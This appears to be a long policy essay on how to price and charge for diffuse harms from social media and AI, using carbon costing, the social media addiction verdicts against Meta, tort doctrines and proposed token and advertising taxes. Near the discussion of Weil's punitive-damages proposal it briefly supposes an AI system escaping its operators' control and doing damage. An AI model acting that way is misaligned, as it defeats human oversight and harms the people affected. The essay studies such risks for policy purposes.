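A user who asks for $100 to leave Facebook assumes that her friends will stay. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured how much college students would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others kept their accounts. They then measured what it would be worth to these students to have the other students deactivate too.

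In the 2023 version of Bursztyn and colleagues' paper, the average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok while others stayed, and $47 to do the same with Instagram. But the same users would pay an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. These figures are consistent if the zero point is a campus where no one has the app.

| Situation over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
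|---|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including the student | −$28 | −$10 |
| Everyone uses it except the student | −$87 | −$57 |

The student stays on TikTok because leaving on her own would make her $59 worse off, even though she would be better off if the app did not exist. An economist who saw only the $59 would conclude that TikTok benefits her. The experiment is the best evidence that a digital product can measurably harm people who don't use it, and it did not depend on a theory of how the harm comes about.

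The −$87 estimate is not yet enough to set a tax rate. It measures the harm to one student when everybody else uses TikTok, while a Pigouvian tax is based on the harm from one more user or one more hour of use. The participants were students, who may be unusually afraid of missing out, and they were considering a four-week change, not a permanent one. They also valued only the harms they could feel, so their answers probably leave out any effect on elections.

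Chatbots could create the same kind of trap. A student might prefer that nobody on her course used AI to write essays but use it anyway because she is competing with classmates who do. The same pair of questions would test whether this is happening.

The money values now available for AI assistants measure what private use is worth to the user. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants bid for weekly subscriptions to four assistants. The researchers picked one assistant at random and sold access at cost to everyone who had bid at least that much. As in the Facebook experiment, the best strategy is to bid what access is worth to you. But someone who feels sure that the cost is below £3 expects the same result from bidding £5 or £50, so very high bids may be unreliable.

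*LifeVal* (2026) instead surveyed people about what they would pay for AI help with everyday activities, such as using legal services. It compared the answers with household spending, wages in the matching occupations and how people said they felt during each activity. The correlation was only moderate, with an R² of about 0.4. This doesn't prove the answers wrong, since household spending covers goods as well as services. In any case, the tax calculation still lacks a value for a subscription's effects on everyone other than the subscriber.

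### The price of a tonne of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the most ambitious attempt to price a diffuse, slow and global harm. It is the value today of all the future harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists estimate how much the tonne will warm the planet, what the warming will do to harvests, health and much else, and what the resulting losses are worth. Then they discount the losses, counting each one for less the later it comes. At 2% a year, a $1,000 loss a century from now counts as $138 today. At 3% it counts as $52, and at 7% as $1.15.

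US officials have used very different figures. The Harvard timeline lists $36 a tonne in 2016, $51 as an interim value under President Biden, and $190 in a 2023 report by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). During President Trump's first term, agencies counted only damage inside the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%, which made the figure much smaller.

Researchers disagree even more widely. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. The median was $39 and the mean, after trimming the extremes, was $132. It also surveyed the experts who wrote those studies, who thought the literature left out important damage and discounted the future too heavily. Reweighting the estimates to match the experts' views raised the mean to $283, with a 5% to 95% range of $32 to $874. Discounting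 explained more of the variation than any other single factor, and climate science cannot settle how much a loss in 2126 should matter now.

Even so, nearly all of that range is well above zero, so a carbon tax at the bottom of it would very probably be better than no tax. But if the true figure were $39, a tax at the $283 mean would be more than twice the damage, and so worse than no tax. There is no comparable lower bound for polarization or lost skills.

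The US government has abandoned its carbon figure. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and not to put a money value on them even when they have to count the tonnes. He argued that such uncertain dollar figures would mislead the public when set against more concrete costs. A month later, the EPA proposed repealing limits on power-plant emissions and put no price on the resulting climate damage (Chemnick, 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). In February 2026 Trump revoked the finding that had obliged the government to regulate greenhouse gases (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*). The idea survives in some states.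 Virginia's governor, for example, included language about it in a new energy plan (Pope, 2026, *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*).

One of the economists who produced the Biden administration's estimates of the social cost of carbon now thinks Trump may have the better argument on this narrow point. *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, the economist's essay for the Center on Global Energy Policy, says the models can yield almost any number if the user swaps one reasonable assumption for another. But it also argues that dropping climate rules because the damage has no price is illogical, since "unquantifiable does not mean small". Britain stopped using damage estimates in 2009 and adopted carbon values consistent with its emissions targets, and the European Union sets strict climate rules without pricing the harm.

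The harm from carbon emissions was easier to value than the harms from AI, because the tonne is a reliable unit for measuring emissions. Even so, after decades of work, the highest estimate of the money value of the harm from a tonne was still 27 times the lowest.

### Values that these methods miss

Some products change what their users want. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, people who had spent four weeks away asked for up to 14% less to stay away longer. The higher price may reflect habit, and the lower one may reflect a month of forgetting what they were missing, so either could be the right one. Using AI could instead raise the price people put on it. Suppose a lawyer who can draft contracts herself would pay $20 a month for an AI system that drafts them. After five years of using it, she can no longer draft and would pay $200. By the usual measure, the product is now worth ten times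 as much to her, although most of the increase comes from the loss of her skill.

People not yet born cannot answer surveys or bid in experiments. This hardly mattered in Alaska, where scientists expected the bird populations to recover within five years, but it matters a great deal for shared knowledge, which in medicine could decline over several generations. Living people may offer to pay on their descendants' behalf, but those offers measure how much they care, not how much their descendants will lose.

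Some respondents reject the idea that they should pay at all. About 18% of the Exxon Valdez respondents said, before anyone had asked for their reasons, that the oil companies should pay for the escort ships. They were willing to pay much less than otherwise similar respondents, though they may have cared just as much about the Sound. Correcting for their protest raised the median willingness to pay from $30 to $37. Arrow and colleagues warned that if such answers are dropped altogether, the remaining sample may no longer represent the public.

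Refusals to name a price are harder to handle when a survey asks what payment people would accept for a harm. Carson and colleagues note that respondents find it implausible that they could personally sell a public good. If a citizen says that no payment would make up for a corrupted election, her answer is clear, but analysts cannot average it with someone else's $50. Asking what she would pay to prevent the corruption produces a number, but that number depends on her income, so democracy is counted as worth more to a rich voter than to a poor one.

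### How large the harm would have to be

An official who cannot say what a harm is worth can still use break-even analysis to work out how much it would have to be worth for a rule to pay for itself. The White House budget office recommends this method in Circular A-4, its 2003 guide to cost-benefit analysis, for important effects that agencies cannot quantify. US agencies have used it for counter-terrorism rules, where nobody knows how many attacks a rule will prevent.

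Let C be the cost of a rule, B the benefits that officials can price, N the number of people affected and q the expected reduction in harm per person. The rule breaks even when preventing one unit of harm is worth (C − B)/(N × q).

Suppose a rule makes social media companies rank hostile posts lower. It costs $500 million a year and affects 100 million people, or $5 per person, and it has no other benefits that officials can price. If it narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees, as in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, it would break even at a value of $3.33 per person per year for each degree.

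| Belief about the rule's effect on the gap | Expected reduction | Break-even value of one degree per person |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to cut it by 1.5 degrees | 1.5 | $3.33 |
| 50% chance of cutting it by 1.5, otherwise no effect | 0.75 | $6.67 |
| 60% chance of cutting it by 1.5, 40% chance of raising it by 1.5 | 0.3 | $16.67 |
| Equally likely to cut it or raise it by 1.5 | 0 | None is high enough |

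A valuation survey can be much less precise for this purpose. A survey that values a degree at between $10 and $60 is far too vague to set a tax, but it would justify the rule in the first two rows. It would leave the decision open in the third row, and it is useless in the last row because the problem there is not the price.

Officials have to judge a rule against a rare disaster by its break-even probability instead. If a collapse of shared medical knowledge would cost $1 trillion, a rule costing $2 billion a year pays for itself by cutting the chance of collapse by 0.2 percentage points a year. For floods, officials can use past records to judge whether a rule would reduce the risk by that much, but nobody has a record of AI causing medical knowledge to collapse. One expert could put the reduction at 2 percentage points and another at 0.002, and the break-even calculation would not show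 which was right.

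## What courts can and cannot compensate

In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles put a dollar value on an injury with no market price. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in her injury. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. A jury can do this by hearing evidence about one person and agreeing on a figure, without a survey or price list.

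K.G.M. first had to get her claim through several stages, and a claim can fail at any of them. A plaintiff needs standing, which is the right to bring the case. The defendant must have owed her a duty and caused her injury. She must prove her losses, and the defendant must have the money to pay. A claim over harm spread thinly across a whole society can fail at every one of these stages.

### Standing and duty

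US federal courts hear a claim only from someone with a concrete injury of her own. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court let those 1,853 people claim damages but not the other 6,332, because a false label in a file that no outsider had read had not yet caused them concrete harm.

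A citizen who sues an AI company because politics has become more hostile has a weaker case than those 6,332 people. Everyone else has the same complaint, and federal judges usually leave such complaints to legislatures. They do hear cases about widespread injuries when each victim has suffered separately, as when a factory poisons a town. State courts can set looser rules, but many still require some injury to the person suing.

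A plaintiff with a real loss cannot recover it in negligence if the defendant had no duty to prevent it. In negligence cases, US courts generally refuse to compensate purely economic loss, which is money lost without any injury to the plaintiff's body or property. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover those losses from the gas company in negligence. The judges saw no clear way to limit such claims, because if a shop could sue, its suppliers could too.

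A business whose website stays broken because nobody posted the fix on a forum is even further removed from the AI company's conduct. The company may also have done nothing legally wrong, since drawing users away from a forum by offering something they prefer is ordinary competition.

Claims about what people read face another obstacle. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online companies from liability for content that other people post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore targeted design features, such as autoplay and endless feeds. This approach works for claims about compulsive use, but less well for claims about persuasion or false information, where the complaint is about the content itself. Section 230 may not protect a chatbot's maker, because its own system writes the text, but the First Amendment could still defeat a claim that the chatbot changed someone's politics.

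### Why small effects on many people go unpaid

In most civil cases, a plaintiff must show that the defendant more likely than not caused her injury. Suppose 10% of teenagers would become depressed without a social media feed and 14% do with it. Among 1,000 teenagers who use the feed, 140 become depressed, 40 of them because of it. If statistics are the only evidence, the chance that the feed caused any one plaintiff's depression is 40 in 140, or 29%. Since that is below 50%, all 140 would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 40 cases it caused.

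If the feed instead raised the share to 21%, the chance that it caused any given case would be 110 in 210, or 52%. All 210 people could win, and the company would pay for 100 cases it did not cause. Under liability, a company therefore pays too little for a harm that adds slightly to a common problem and can pay too much for one that doubles the background rate. Researchers have so far measured only small shifts in political hostility.

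The jurors in K.G.M. had more than statistics to consider. They spent five weeks on evidence about the plaintiff's own case, and the "substantial factor" test allows for other causes. Meta responded, ABC News reports, that teenagers' mental health is too complicated to blame on any one app. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, considers causation one of the companies' better defences because it is hard to show that a specific feature caused a plaintiff's harm (quoted in Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). But he thinks the argument is too subtle to rely on in front of a jury that dislikes the defendant.

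AI often increases the number of companies that may be responsible for a harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American developer. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local firm is the clearer defendant, and it is unsettled whether the developer is liable too.

### What the verdict left out

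The award covers one woman's injury, not the harm to students who wish an app did not exist but stay on it because their friends do. The TikTok experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues suggests that this harm is real. The jury also did not have to subtract any good that the platforms do for other people. The verdict sets no price on anything a company can count in advance, such as an hour of a teenager's use.

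Many verdicts together could give companies a rough price for the harm. Bansal reports that courts have combined more than 3,000 cases in a California proceeding and more than 3,000 in a federal one. Judges pick a few "bellwether" cases to try first so both sides can learn how often plaintiffs win and how much juries award.

So far the companies have mostly avoided verdicts in the sample cases by settling. A bellwether case due for trial in July never reached court because TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with the plaintiff, who then dropped her case against Meta. The next Los Angeles trial, which joined the claims of two teenagers against Snapchat and the other platforms, ended on November 2, when Snap became the last of the four companies to settle. The terms are confidential. Eric Goldman, another law professor, told Bansal that litigants who opt out of the sample leave everyone without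 the data it was meant to supply.

K.G.M.'s verdict may not stand. The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in early June to overturn it or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7 and YouTube did so on July 13, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta's appeal was still pending in early November.

### Upset, psychological injury and EU law

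European courts will compensate some injuries when American federal courts might not hear the claim. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to guess citizens' political leanings, and one man claimed €1,000 because he was offended by the party it assigned him. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that data-protection law sets no minimum level of seriousness for non-material damage, which includes distress. But he still had to prove that he had suffered damage, not just a breach of the rules. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested about €100 for a Facebook user who had lost control of his data when outsiders scraped it from the site.

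These cases lower the amount of harm a person must prove, which helps when a company has slightly wronged each of a million people, but not when nobody can identify the people it harmed.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so victims can recover for harm caused by a defect without proving that the maker was careless. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The outer time limit for claims is usually ten years, but it is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

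A teenager with diagnosed depression might be able to claim compensation under the directive, but a voter who finds politics nastier could not. Purely economic loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not by themselves create liability under it.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have applied to fault-based claims and let courts presume that a company's breach of duty had led to the AI output that caused the damage. Tran treats both measures as recognition that people harmed by AI struggle to obtain evidence. The withdrawal matters little for diffuse harms, because the directive too would have required an identifiable victim with damage that national law recognised.

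### Charging for the repair

A government can sue for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, without identifying individual victims. The classic cases involve blocked roads and polluted rivers. The usual remedy is abatement, in which the defendant stops the nuisance or pays to clean it up. The court then needs to estimate the cost of the cleanup, which is often easier than estimating the value of the harm.

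New Mexico won such a case against Meta in August 2026. Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared the company's platforms to factories and children's psychological harm to the pollution factories produce, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, about $270 per state resident, for treatment and prevention. *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay* (Lopez, 2026) describes the money as funding for an abatement programme.

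If a programme repairs the whole harm, its cost is the right amount to charge, even if people would have paid far more to avoid the harm. Society has lost only what it spent on the repair, plus whatever victims suffered in the meantime. But a mental health programme may repair only part of the harm, and then charging its cost could be far too little or, if the programme does little good, too much.

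The judge also ordered changes to the platforms, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. He did not restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or algorithmic recommendations, because competitors use them too and a restriction on Meta alone would put it at a disadvantage. A lawsuit against one company is a poor way to change a practice that a whole industry shares. Meta said it would appeal, and the order set no deadline for the changes.

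*Taken for a Googley Ride* (Boninger, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 school districts have filed complaints against social media companies, claiming among other things the cost of helping students with the effects of the platforms. Claiming this cost turns part of a diffuse harm into spending that a district can document. The first district due for trial, Breathitt County in Kentucky, settled in May. Boninger criticises its agreement with Google for entrenching the company's products in the district's schools and for releasing Google from responsibility for future harms, the size of which nobody can yet estimate.

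Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, ruling that the state's nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. A state that sued over weakened shared knowledge would also have to convince a court that the public has a common right to it. If the state won, an order to fund public forums and repositories could be a good remedy, because it would improve the pooling of knowledge, the most attractive policy in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues.

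### Penalties without proof of loss

Some statutes set a sum for each violation, so no one has to prove a loss. A private plaintiff still needs a concrete injury to sue in federal court, as the TransUnion case showed, but a state can enforce its own consumer law in its own courts.

New Mexico brought a second case against Meta, over false statements about privacy on Facebook. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury found 43,899,725 violations. At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been nearly $219.5 billion. The judge set it at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Meta had argued for at most $3.45 billion, and objected that the state never showed that any New Mexican had seen the statements, relied on them or been harmed by them.

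Meta's $25 billion penalty in New Mexico comes to about $12,000 per resident, according to *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026). That summer Meta had paid $459 million to resolve cases from 46 states and two territories, an average of less than $10 million each. These sums are too inconsistent to be plausible estimates of harm. They make more sense as punishment for breaking a rule, which need not match the harm as long as companies can tell what the rule requires.

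Someone must still define the violation, and a false promise about privacy is easier to define than a contribution to polarization. Schuettler notes that the same jury rejected the state's claims that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19.

Large theoretical penalties give states bargaining power. In August, Meta settled with 48 states over harm to children for up to $18 billion, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), or up to $17.1 billion, according to Bansal. The trial that the deal ended could have cost Meta as much as $1.4 trillion, Maxwell reports in *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (2026). The settlement's maximum is a little over 1% of that. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference reflects doubt about the harm and how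 much reflects doubt that any judge would impose such a sum.

### Dividing the bill by market share

Sometimes victims can prove what hurt them but not who made it. Many companies sold DES, a drug for pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters decades later. The daughters often could not find out which company's pills their mothers had taken. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share.

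Market-share liability was fair for the pills because they were chemically identical, so a company with 30% of sales had probably caused about 30% of the injuries. But some chatbots cause more harm than others. Suppose a careless company and a careful one each have half the market, and their chatbots cause ten injuries of $1 million each, nine of them from the careless company's chatbot. Under market-share liability, each company pays $5 million, which is $4 million too little for the careless company and $4 million too much for the careful one. Both then have less reason to make their products safer.

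The DES rule also addresses only which company was responsible. The cancer was so rare in young women that doctors could be fairly sure the drug had caused it. Depression and political hostility have many causes, so a plaintiff would first need to show that AI was involved at all.

### Multiplying damages by an unknown number

If injurers pay for only a share p of the harm they do, the textbook correction is to multiply each award by 1/p. If a chatbot's bad advice does $100,000 of harm to each victim and a court believes that one victim in ten sues, the court would award each plaintiff $1 million.

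| Share of victims who actually sue | Average payment per victim | Payment compared with harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | 5 times too high |
| 10% | $100,000 | Correct |
| 2% | $20,000 | 5 times too low |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | 100 times too low |

The multiplier is only as accurate as the court's estimate of p, the share of cases that reach a court, and estimating p requires counting the cases that never do. For chemical spills, inspectors could search a random sample of roads and count the unreported spills. For bad advice from a chatbot, they would have to find people who may not know that the advice was bad. p can also rise as soon as a court applies the multiplier, because a $1 million award encourages other victims to sue.

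Small differences in p, the share of victims who sue, can greatly change the total damages. Suppose 6,000 people sue over social media and each has suffered $3 million of harm. Each should receive $30 million if they are a tenth of all victims, but $300 million if they are a hundredth. In the second case the total would be $1.8 trillion, which is Schuettler's figure for Meta's entire market value.

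The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be lawful. Courts can therefore correct for undetected violations if about one in ten is caught, but not if the share is lower. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case, which is the purpose of multiplying damages. Legislatures have more freedom. US antitrust law already triples damages, which would be the right correction if victims caught one violation in three.

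### Disasters too large to pay for

Some possible AI disasters would bankrupt any company, or leave nobody to sue it. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes making companies pay for these uninsurable risks through punitive damages when a smaller, related accident occurs.

Suppose each release of an AI system carries a 1-in-100 chance of a $10 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million per release. The company will never pay for the catastrophe itself, so the court collects that amount through punitive damages for the smaller accidents. Since only one release in a hundred leads to such an accident, each punitive award must be $1 billion. The company's expected liability then equals the whole expected harm when it decides whether to release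 the system.

The right award is $100 million if the true chance of catastrophe is one in a million, and $10 billion if it is one in 10,000. The court therefore needs a probability that experts dispute, much as it needs p for the multiplier. Even the middle figure is 100 times the compensation for the accident, far above what the Supreme Court normally allows. A company could also reduce its expected liability by preventing the small accidents and ignoring the large risk. To counter this, Weil proposes larger awards where preventing the accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk.

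The proposal suits sudden disasters that might follow smaller accidents, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control and doing limited damage. But the slow decline of a public forum may never produce an accident for which a court could make anyone pay.

### Insurers and bankrupt defendants

Insurance can enable a small company to pay damages, and insurers can reward care with lower premiums before anything goes wrong. Tran describes insurers piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors, where victims and their losses are fairly easy to identify and count. But Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

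Insurers have good reason to worry about losses that happen together. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. But if all the firms use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer faces a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The expected loss is unchanged, but the insurer needs about 50 times as much in reserve.

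Meta can pay large judgments without insurance. Its 2025 profit was about $60 billion, according to the Associated Press article *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The $942 million Meta owed New Mexico for harm to children, including a $375 million jury penalty from March, equals less than six days of that profit.

Character.AI, a chatbot companion service once worth more than $1 billion, had far less money for damages. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used the service, and it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. According to the company's announcement in early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. That would cover about five awards the size of K.G.M.'s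 if no other creditor were paid. The company says the service will keep running. In a bankruptcy sale of this kind, the buyer can usually take over the business without the seller's debts, so victims whose injuries come to light later may find that the company that owed them money no longer exists, even though the chatbot is still running.

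## Taxes on a measurable stand-in

A tax collected every month brings in money even if the company has none left by the time its victims sue. But a tax must be based on a quantity, so where nobody can measure the harm itself, a government can tax a measurable proxy for it. Governments have done this with farm pollution for decades.

### Fertiliser and runoff

Rain washes fertiliser off fields and into rivers, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen fish need. This runoff is hard to measure because it seeps out along the whole edge of a farm, not through a single pipe that an inspector could meter, as at a factory. Some European governments have therefore taxed fertiliser itself, which shops already weigh and bill for.

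The tax works well only if the proxy rises and falls with the harm. Suppose each tonne of fertiliser does $50 of damage when used on a riverside farm and $10 when used on an inland farm. As with the diesel generator, the first tonne is worth about $100 to each farm and each further tonne is worth $2 less. Without a tax, each farm uses 50 tonnes. The best outcome would be 25 tonnes beside the river and 45 inland, but the shop cannot tell where a sack will end up, so both farms pay the same tax. The best single rate is $30, the average of the two damage figures. At that rate both farms use 35 tonnes, which is ten too many beside the river and ten too few inland.

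| Harm per tonne, riverside | Harm per tonne, inland | Loss with no tax | Loss with a $30 tax | Share of loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $30 | $450 | $0 | 100% |
| $50 | $10 | $650 | $200 | 69% |
| $60 | $0 | $900 | $450 | 50% |
| $90 | −$30 | $2,250 | $1,800 | 20% |

The tax gains society $450 in every row, but more of the loss remains as harm per tonne varies more across farms. If all farms respond equally to price, the tax removes a share m²/(m² + v) of the loss, where m is the average harm per tonne and v is its variance across farms. In the last row, each tonne used inland benefits outsiders by $30. That is unlikely for fertiliser, but an hour with a chatbot could easily add to shared knowledge in one case and weaken it in another.

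Gasoline is a weak proxy for air pollution because some cars emit far more per gallon than others. Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, found that even the best single gasoline tax would remove less than a third of the loss from this pollution. Combining several proxies can do better. Fullerton and West (2010), in *Control of Car Pollution*, simulated taxes on gasoline, engine size and vehicle age, and found that some combinations performed quite well even though every driver faced the same rates.

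A tax on a stand-in works only if the cheapest way to reduce the tax also reduces the harm. A farmer who replaces taxed fertiliser with untaxed manure pays less but may pollute the river just as much. Denmark taxed pesticides by value until 2013, so a cheap, toxic product could carry less tax than an expensive, mild one. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Load tax related to plant protection products* explains that the tax now depends on each product's risk to health and the environment. According to a summary on Chemycal of the Danish evaluation, farmers switched to less harmful products and the average pesticide load per hectare fell by 16% between 2012 and 2017. A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of that fall the tax caused.

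Denmark could make this change because toxicologists had tested the products. Nobody has comparable measurements of how much each AI product polarizes its users or weakens their skills.

### Advertising revenue and captured attention

The economist Paul Romer wants governments to tax what platforms earn from online advertising, at rates that rise with revenue, so that more platforms charge subscriptions instead. Acemoglu and Johnson want a similar tax of 50% on annual revenue above $500 million. Maryland enacted a smaller version in 2021, with rates from 2.5% to 10% depending on a company's worldwide revenue.

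A tax on advertising revenue may change a feed less than its rate suggests. Suppose a hostile feed earns a platform $10 a month per user in advertising and a calmer one earns $9. After a 50% tax they earn $5 and $4.50, so the platform keeps the hostile feed. The tax changes the decision only if the platform can earn money in a way that isn't taxed. For example, a subscription that brings in $6 a month per user would earn less than either feed before the tax but more than both after it.

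A company that stops selling its users' time to advertisers has less reason to waste it, though it still wants users to renew their subscriptions. If it instead replaced advertising with commissions on what people buy in the app, it would have as much reason as before to keep them scrolling. Popa-Wyatt (2026), in *To Curb Online Harm to Children, Tax Amplification*, objects that a platform could spread more harmful content without paying more tax if its advertising revenue stayed the same.

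Belgroun, Michel and Gandon propose taxing the capture of attention instead. They regard attention as a common resource that companies overuse. They argue that governments should act before scientists have settled which designs cause which harms, and cite the writer James Williams, who compared waiting for proof to checking that an approaching army has bullets in its guns.

Precaution may justify a tax, but it does not identify which minutes of attention cause harm. A tax per minute would charge six times as much for an hour-long lesson as for a ten-minute quarrel. A platform could also reduce its bill by showing shorter, more provocative posts that earn the same advertising revenue in less time.

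### Amplified content and measured polarization

Popa-Wyatt proposes a levy on the "harmful content exposure rate". An independent regulator would define categories of harmful content, and each platform would pay according to what share of the items its users see falls into those categories. She does not specify a tax rate. She points out that YouTube already publishes an estimate of the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, and suggests collecting the levy through Britain's existing tax on digital services.

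This proxy is closer to the harm than revenue or time is, and a company can reduce it by changing its ranking algorithm. Popa-Wyatt compares a tax on it to Britain's levy on sugary drinks, which led manufacturers to change their recipes. An experiment by Piccardi and colleagues also gives some support for the proxy in the case of political hostility, because users felt slightly warmer toward the other party after a week with fewer hostile posts.

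A platform can reduce a tax on its share of harmful content without removing any of that content. If it shows 10 million harmful items among 100 million, its exposure rate is 10%. It can halve that rate by adding 100 million harmless clips, and its users will still see 10 million harmful items. Charging for each harmful item would remove this loophole, but a company might then steer harmful material into private groups, where auditors see less of it. In the United States, a government list of harmful content would also face a challenge under the First Amendment.

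*Negative Externalities of Digital Platforms Should Be Taxed* (2023), an essay by Helena Puig Larrauri published by ICTworks, considers taxing polarization directly. Each company would pay according to its "polarization footprint", a measure of how divisive content and interactions spread across its whole platform. Puig Larrauri doubts that anyone can define and measure this well enough. A company could lower its footprint by driving away its angriest users, who would be just as angry elsewhere. Charging every platform according to hostility in the whole country would remove the incentive to do this, but no single company would then control its own bill.

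Puig Larrauri also examines taxes on proxies for polarisation. One is a tax on the databases behind recommendations, at a rate that rises with their size. A company could avoid the higher rates by dividing its data among subsidiaries, and the tax would also fall on the many useful personalised recommendations that have nothing to do with politics. She considers taxes on data centres, data processing and data brokers as well, and concludes that none of these proxies is adequate.

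### Tokens and AI revenue

AI companies measure usage in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often part of a word. An op-ed in The American Prospect argues that a government could tax tokens without creating a new way to measure usage, because the companies already count them to bill their largest customers.

In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced a bill that would tax large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and would increase as unemployment rises above that. The money would pay for public jobs.

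Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, that the bill uses two measures to stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. Under a charge per token alone, a company could halve its tax by doubling the amount of text in each token. At the bill's starting rates, the token measure applies only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue, so it would matter mainly for a company that gave away much of its service.

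A company could still sell AI as part of an office software package and attribute most of the price to the other software. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could also let companies avoid the tax. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, explains that a company running such a model would owe the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs. But the company could run the model on its own computers and claim that the staff had left for other reasons.

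Casar designed the token tax around unemployment, and token use would be a poor proxy for lost skills. A tutor that guides a student through ten hints uses more tokens than one that gives the answer. In the fractions experiment by Grace Liu and colleagues, people who asked for hints did better afterwards than those who asked for answers, so a charge per token could encourage the more damaging kind of help.

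### Which AI taxes exist

Virginia's electricity tax is already in force. The federal proposals below come mostly from Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

| Measure | What it taxes | Rate | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's data-centre tax | Electricity | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | In force since July 2026 |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | Token value or AI revenue | 2% or 3% to start | Introduced August 2026 |
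| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (Salinas) | Electricity at data centres over one megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Introduced August 2026 |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | Ownership of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 50%, once, in shares | Introduced June 2026 |
| Senator Wyden's proposal | Data-centre operators' gross receipts | None given | Draft published August 2026 |

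Bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey, 2026) reports that President Trump has threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, but had not yet discussed it with his staff. On December 3 Trump signed a law that makes large computing sites pay for the electricity infrastructure built to serve them, according to *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned* (EconoTimes, 2026). Because that charge covers a known cost, it is much easier to calculate than a tax on harm.

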